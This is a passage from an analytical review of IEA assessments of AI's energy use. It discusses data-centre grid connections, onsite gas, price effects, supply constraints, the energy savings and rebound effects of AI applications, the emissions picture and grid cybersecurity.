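At $700 per MWh, cutting 26 GWh of use costs about $18 million a year. A gigawatt of servers costs some $30 billion and lasts perhaps five years, so it loses about $16 million in value every day. By this rough estimate, an operator who accepted such cuts for five years would come out ahead if the cuts let the site open a week earlier. Batteries can cost even less. The IEA puts their cost below $100 per MWh if they run about 300 times a year, and grid stress events last only three to five hours on average.

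Other obstacles are harder to solve with money. Colocation operators don't control their customers' computing, and noise and pollution rules limit the use of backup generators. The IEA's test also looks at peak demand across the whole system, so it doesn't show that a particular local line can carry the load. The agency warns that grids will still need reinforcement. Flexibility can bring many data centres online sooner, but the 70 GW is best treated as an upper limit.

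### Generating power on site

Some American developers plan to avoid the queue for a grid connection by installing their own gas turbines. A turbine is typically available for 85% to 95% of the year, whereas data centres often aim for 99.999%, which allows about five minutes of interruption a year. Spencer and colleagues calculate that a 1 GW site therefore needs 1.3 to 1.7 GW of turbines, so that several can be out of service at once. A fault in a shared gas pipeline could still stop them all.

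The spare turbines make the electricity expensive. If turbines are available 85% of the time, the electricity costs about $180 to $220 per MWh, while large industrial customers in Louisiana and Texas can pay as little as $60 for grid power. The site also needs batteries or other fast storage, because the load from AI computing can change faster than a gas turbine can follow. In one documented case, the load of a block of AI servers jumped from 6 to 30 megawatts in a quarter of a second.

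Satellite images show that 75% of the 50 GW of these plants that Spencer and colleagues could track was still at the pre-construction stage in February 2026. They expect 15 to 27 GW of onsite gas worldwide by 2030, enough for about 9 to 20 GW of data centre demand. In the United States, it could cover 6% to 13% of the growth in data centre capacity. Turbines take about five years to arrive, so a developer who orders one now may wait as long as they would for a grid connection. Onsite gas will help developers who have already ordered turbines, but most others will still need the grid.

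### When data centres raise electricity prices

A new data centre can push other customers' bills up or down. Suppose a local grid costs $1 billion a year to run and delivers 20 TWh, or $50 per MWh. If a data centre adds 5 TWh and the grid has room for it, the average cost falls to $40. If the utility instead has to spend another $400 million a year on lines and equipment, the average cost rises to $56. Spare capacity and steady use tend to lower prices, while tight supply and rapid growth in one place tend to raise them.

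Spencer and colleagues found no clear link between growth in electricity demand and changes in retail prices across US states, European countries and parts of Asia from 2019 to 2024. The comparison leaves out the most recent growth in demand and does not adjust for fuel prices, taxes or the 2022 energy crisis. State averages can also hide price increases near a cluster of data centres.

The evidence of an effect is stronger in PJM, the grid region that includes Northern Virginia. PJM holds auctions in which it pays power plants to be available in future years, and prices in the two latest auctions reached the regulatory cap. Monitoring Analytics, the region's independent market monitor, named projected data-centre demand as a key cause. Delays in connecting new power plants and changes in how PJM credits gas plants also contributed. Customers there can end up paying for power capacity to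 serve data centres that haven't been built. In Texas, by contrast, traders in early 2026 expected fairly flat prices to 2030, probably because they expected new solar, wind and batteries to keep up with demand and many proposed data centres never to be built.

Who pays to expand the grid is partly a political choice. A data centre usually pays for the line that connects it, but in the United States and western Europe, utilities have generally charged all customers for upgrades to the wider grid. Regulators or utilities in 24 US states have approved or proposed protections, such as requiring data centres to make minimum payments for up to 20 years and to pay a fee if they close early. These measures protect utilities from losses better than they protect households, and few states require data centres to cover their full costs.

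### Power, chips or capital?

Market prices suggest that chips, and memory in particular, were the tightest limit on the world total in early 2026. Spencer and colleagues report that memory prices rose about tenfold between late 2024 and early 2026, while stocks fell from almost four months' supply to about three weeks'. If a lack of power had been holding back most purchases, unsold memory should have piled up. Power was also not scarce enough to stop the largest builders. The very large American AI sites that the IEA tracks by satellite tripled their estimated capacity in 18 months, to more than 6 GW.

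Power matters more for individual projects, because chips can be sent to another site but a transmission line can't be moved. Power may also become the main limit later in the decade, because the memory shortage may ease after 2027 as new factories open, while turbines and transmission lines take longer to build. Local opposition could add to the delays. The research group Data Center Watch counted 20 American projects, worth $98 billion, that opponents blocked or delayed in the second quarter of 2025.

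Capital could become a bigger constraint than both, because the big technology companies now have to borrow to keep building. Energy accounts for only about 20% of the investment the Base Case requires, so higher electricity prices alone are unlikely to deter them. If lenders pulled back, utilities that had already built lines and plants for data centres that never got built would have to recover the cost from their other customers or absorb it themselves.

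## What AI could do for energy use, emissions and security

Most of the savings that the IEA attributes to AI come from running existing equipment better. Software uses sensor data to predict what a furnace, building or truck will need, and adjusts the settings. The agency's analysts collected published examples and estimated the savings by 2035 if such uses spread through whole sectors. They call this the Widespread Adoption Case. They left out anything AI might help to invent, and assumed that people don't use more energy when energy services become cheaper.

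### How the savings arise

Grid operators usually give each power line a fixed limit, because a heavily loaded line heats up. Cold air and wind cool the line, so on many days it could safely carry more. Operators who monitor these conditions can raise the limit by 20 to 30% for around 90% of the year. This is called dynamic line rating, and the IEA estimates that it could free 115 to 175 GW of transmission capacity worldwide. Building that capacity as new lines would cost $35 to 52 billion. Equipping a line for dynamic rating costs a few hundred thousand dollars, and the American utility PPL saved $65 million in one year on a single line.

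AI is only partly responsible for those 175 GW. Dynamic line rating works without AI, which mainly helps operators decide how to use the extra capacity. The extra capacity is also smallest on hot, still days, when air conditioning pushes up demand.

AI can also shorten power cuts. Software that compares sensor readings along a network can place a fault within a 100-metre stretch in seconds, so repair crews don't have to search for it. The IEA estimates that this reduces outage time by 30 to 50%. Grid operators are still wary of using AI in live operations. In the agency's survey of operators from 13 countries, nearly 70% used AI to plan maintenance and operations, but only 23% used it in real time. Regulators expect operators to document the reasons for their decisions, and AI systems could not produce reliable explanations for theirs.

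AI could save the most energy in industry, about 8 exajoules (EJ) a year by 2035. One exajoule is about 278 TWh. The world's final energy use (the energy delivered to consumers) is around 450 EJ a year. In a steel or cement plant, software trained on past sensor readings looks for settings that give the same output with less fuel. ArcelorMittal saved 3% at a steel plant in Luxembourg and expects to recover the cost in under two years. A Czech cement plant saved 2.2%.

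Heavy industry already manages its energy costs closely, so the IEA expects larger savings from lighter industries such as machinery and electronics, which account for 5.2 of the 8 EJ. Factories run by Siemens, Schneider Electric and Nvidia cut energy use per unit of output by 25 to 42%, but they combined AI process control with other changes, such as robotics, so it is unclear how much of the cut came from AI. Siemens and Schneider also sell industrial automation, so their own factories are unlikely to be typical.

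In buildings, AI software learns how quickly rooms warm up and cool down, then uses weather forecasts and expected occupancy to run heating and cooling only when needed. A Swedish municipal company installed such a system in more than 600 schools, with nearly 10,000 sensors and settings that update every 15 minutes. The company used around 10% less electricity than with its previous automatic controls. Wide use of these systems could save just over 300 TWh in 2035, or 5% of the electricity used for heating and cooling. Most of the savings would come from commercial buildings, because few homes have the necessary controls.

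Transport could save about 4.5 EJ. Trucks in the European Union run empty for 20% of the distance they cover. Software can match them with loads, route them around traffic and warn drivers who brake or accelerate too hard. According to studies cited by the IEA, better routes alone save 2 to 15% of fuel.

The estimates for industry, transport and buildings add up to about 13.6 EJ. In their 2026 update, Spencer and colleagues gave a total of 13.5 EJ, or 3% of final energy use. They took this figure from the 2025 analysis, so it does not independently confirm the earlier estimates.

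### Oil, gas and new materials

Oil and gas companies adopted AI early because they must interpret huge amounts of seismic data, the echoes of sound waves sent underground. AI helps them model a reservoir in hours instead of months and drill fewer exploration wells. The IEA estimates that AI could cut the cost of developing and operating a new deepwater project, about $25 a barrel, by up to 10%, or about $2.50 a barrel.

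AI can also find methane leaks. If companies continuously monitored the sites they now inspect once a quarter or less often, they could avoid emitting nearly 2 million tonnes (Mt) of methane a year, equivalent to about 60 Mt of carbon dioxide.

Cheaper oil offsets some of that gain because people burn more of it. The IEA calculates that a $10 fall in the oil price would add as much carbon dioxide as 20 million cars emit. Based on its figure elsewhere of 4.5 EJ for the energy use of 120 million cars, the increase would be roughly 50 Mt a year, nearly as much as the methane savings. The $10 fall is illustrative, and AI would probably lower the price by much less.

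The agency defends using AI in oil and gas production by arguing that output from existing fields falls faster than demand would, even if countries met their climate goals. Companies will therefore need to keep investing, and AI can make the new supply cheaper and cleaner. This is a good argument for using AI to find leaks, but a weaker one for using it in exploration, because lower costs also make it profitable to develop fields that companies would otherwise leave alone.

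Better maintenance could keep power plants running four years longer, which by 2035 would postpone the retirement of 120 GW of wind power but also 170 GW of coal. The IEA counts this as a saving on new plants. Whether it raises emissions depends on what would have replaced the coal.

AI can predict how new materials will behave, so chemists need to make only the most promising ones. Researchers have produced only 0.01% of the possible materials for next-generation solar panels. Spencer and colleagues describe an American laboratory where AI predicted the properties of battery materials 1,500 times faster than the standard physics calculation. One candidate could reduce the lithium in a battery by about 70%. But a faster search shortens only one stage of a process that often takes decades, and bringing a product to market is often harder than discovering it. The IEA was right to leave such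 discoveries out of its estimate for 2035.

### The climate argument

The IEA estimates that generating electricity for data centres emitted about 180 Mt of carbon dioxide in 2024, or 0.5% of all emissions from burning fuel. In the Base Case, these emissions peak around 2030 and fall to about 300 Mt in 2035. In the Lift-Off Case, they reach 500 Mt. Wide use of existing AI applications could avoid 1,400 Mt in 2035, nearly five times the Base Case emissions. The IEA gives this as around 5% of energy-related emissions in its summary and around 4% in the detailed chapter. It concludes that data centres emit too little to justify the fear that AI will accelerate climate change, but that AI would not cut emissions enough to solve the problem.

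The 300 Mt estimate depends on a much cleaner electricity supply. Dividing emissions by consumption gives about 430 grams of carbon dioxide per kilowatt-hour in 2024 and 250 in 2035. At the 2024 rate, the 1,200 TWh consumed in 2035 would produce about 520 Mt. Nuclear power is expected to supply roughly 175 TWh more a year by 2035, and replacing that with gas power at around 400 grams per kilowatt-hour would add about 70 Mt. In 2026 the IEA raised its estimate for 2035 to around 350 Mt, about 2% of power sector emissions. The increase is consistent with the larger role of gas in its updated projections.

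Even 520 Mt would be a small share of the world total, so the agency's answer to the fears holds globally. It is less reassuring for the United States, where data centres' share of emissions from burning fuel reaches 3.3% in the Base Case and 4.5% in the Lift-Off Case. Data centres are also among the few sectors whose emissions are still growing.

The 1,400 Mt is much less certain, because the IEA projects data centres' emissions but only estimates how much AI could cut emissions if companies adopted it widely. It acknowledges that there is no momentum towards adoption on that scale. It would take a little over a fifth of the potential reduction to offset the 300 Mt, and more than a third to offset the Lift-Off emissions. The examples behind the estimate probably also make AI look more effective than it is, since companies are more likely to publish their successes than their failures.

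Macao News' *AI’s voracious demand for power is transforming the energy industry* objected that the 2025 report offered little evidence that the beneficial uses of AI would spread. A year later, Eco-Business' *AI’s energy appetite is outpacing deployment of AI-based climate solutions* contrasted the rush to build data centres with energy companies' slow adoption of AI. In the 2026 update, Spencer and colleagues found that most successes so far were individual projects, which largely supports both criticisms.

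The comparison also sets the emissions of one group of systems against the savings of another. Data centres' emissions include those from email, video streaming and all their other work. Many of the energy-saving products rely on older kinds of machine learning, and Spencer and colleagues note that specialised models typically use a tiny fraction of the energy of the large general-purpose models behind the data centre boom. A steelmaker could therefore save fuel with AI even if developers built far fewer data centres, so the savings do little to justify building them. Large models do contribute somewhat to the savings, because techniques developed for them improve specialised models, and language models can help engineers use those specialised models.

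### When savings lead to more use

As with cheaper computing, greater efficiency elsewhere can lead people to use more of a service, which economists call a rebound effect. The IEA's main example is the self-driving car, which could use over 20% less fuel than an ordinary car by braking and idling less and choosing better routes. If cheap rides led people to travel 25% farther by car, the saving would disappear.

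Some of those extra trips would replace trips on public transport. A passenger who switches from a bus to a self-driving taxi adds a car journey, while the bus usually still runs. This is already a concern in some cities. By the end of 2024, Waymo's self-driving taxis had matched the ride-hailing company Lyft's 22% market share in San Francisco. Electric taxis charged with clean power would limit emissions, but they would still use energy and road space.

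The IEA tested a low and a high rebound and found materially different net effects on emissions. It did not estimate an upper limit on the rebound, because nobody knows how far people would change their habits. Without that limit, the IEA cannot establish from its figures that AI will reduce emissions overall.

### Faster economic growth

AI could also raise energy demand by speeding up economic growth. For the 2026 update, Spencer and colleagues worked with the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries. OECD economists started from experiments on how much faster people complete tasks with AI, estimated the effect on each industry, and traced how those effects spread through trade. They found that AI could make the world economy 1.3 to 3.8% larger in 2035 than it otherwise would be.

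Using its energy models, the IEA then estimated that energy demand would rise by 0.9 to 2.6%, or 6 to 19 EJ. Demand rises by less than output because much of the growth is in services such as finance and software, and in rich countries, where extra income leads to relatively little extra energy use. The IEA's summary gives the increase as 1 to 4%. That is the rounded range for economic output, so the summary may have used the wrong figures.

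| Effect of AI in 2035 | Size | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Data centres' electricity use, including work other than AI | about 4.3 EJ (1,200 TWh) in the Base Case | forecasts of equipment sales, extended after 2028 |
| Savings from existing AI applications | up to 13.5 EJ of final energy | case studies scaled up to whole sectors |
| Extra demand from economic growth | 6 to 19 EJ of total energy | OECD growth estimates and IEA energy models |

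The savings cannot simply be subtracted from the growth effect to get a net figure, which would range from a saving of 7.5 EJ to an increase of 5.5 EJ. The savings are in final energy, while the growth effect is in total energy, which also includes the energy that power plants lose as heat. Both also depend on how widely companies adopt AI. If they adopted it widely enough to save 13.5 EJ, economic growth would probably be near the top of its range too. Some of the money they saved on energy would also add to growth, so the estimates overlap.

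For these reasons, Spencer and colleagues decline to calculate a net effect. The agency's long-term scenarios include data centres' electricity demand but neither the savings nor the growth effect. The growth range covers only moderate outcomes. The update cites work by the economists Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh in which output grows by 18% a year if AI reaches human-level general intelligence. The IEA did not model the energy use of such an economy.

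### Why energy companies are slow to adopt AI

Energy companies surveyed by the IEA most often named a lack of digital skills as the greatest barrier to using AI. Spencer and colleagues report that from 2018 to 2024, the share of AI specialists among staff in utilities, oil, gas and mining was 40% lower than in industries such as finance and technology. Another problem is data, which utilities store in old, incompatible systems. Open-data policies cover only 10% of the world's electricity.

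Much equipment can't supply data. Smart meters make up 43% of electricity meters and 10 to 15% of gas meters, and just over a quarter of cars have a digital connection. These gaps will narrow as owners replace old equipment, but more slowly in buildings and factories, which last for decades.

The way regulators set utilities' earnings may be harder to change. In many countries a utility earns an approved return on what it invests, so even with trained engineers, it profits more from building a new power line than from buying cheap software that gets the same capacity out of an old one.

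### Security

The sensors and connections that make AI useful also give attackers more ways in. The IEA reported in 2025 that cyberattacks on energy utilities had tripled in four years and that AI had made them more sophisticated. The tripling alone doesn't show how many attacks used AI. In 2026 the IEA warned that AI could make such attacks easier and more powerful, and noted that data centres had become targets in conflict zones.

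Utilities also use AI to defend themselves and to spot equipment that is about to fail. In the United States, AI tools monitor more than 10,000 transformers and 22,000 circuit breakers, and Spencer and colleagues credit this monitoring with significantly fewer outages. The IEA also says that satellites and sensors equipped with AI can detect incidents at energy sites 500 times faster than traditional ground-based methods. Its source for that figure is a World Meteorological Organization article about wildfires, so the figure is weak evidence about detecting sabotage or damaged equipment.

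Some AI systems both strengthen the grid and expose it to attack. One European platform controls heating and cooling in 250,000 buildings and can cut demand by 2 GW when the grid is short of power. An attacker who took control of it could switch the same load on or off when that would do the most harm. Operators can reduce this risk by limiting how much load any one system can change at once and by keeping manual controls.
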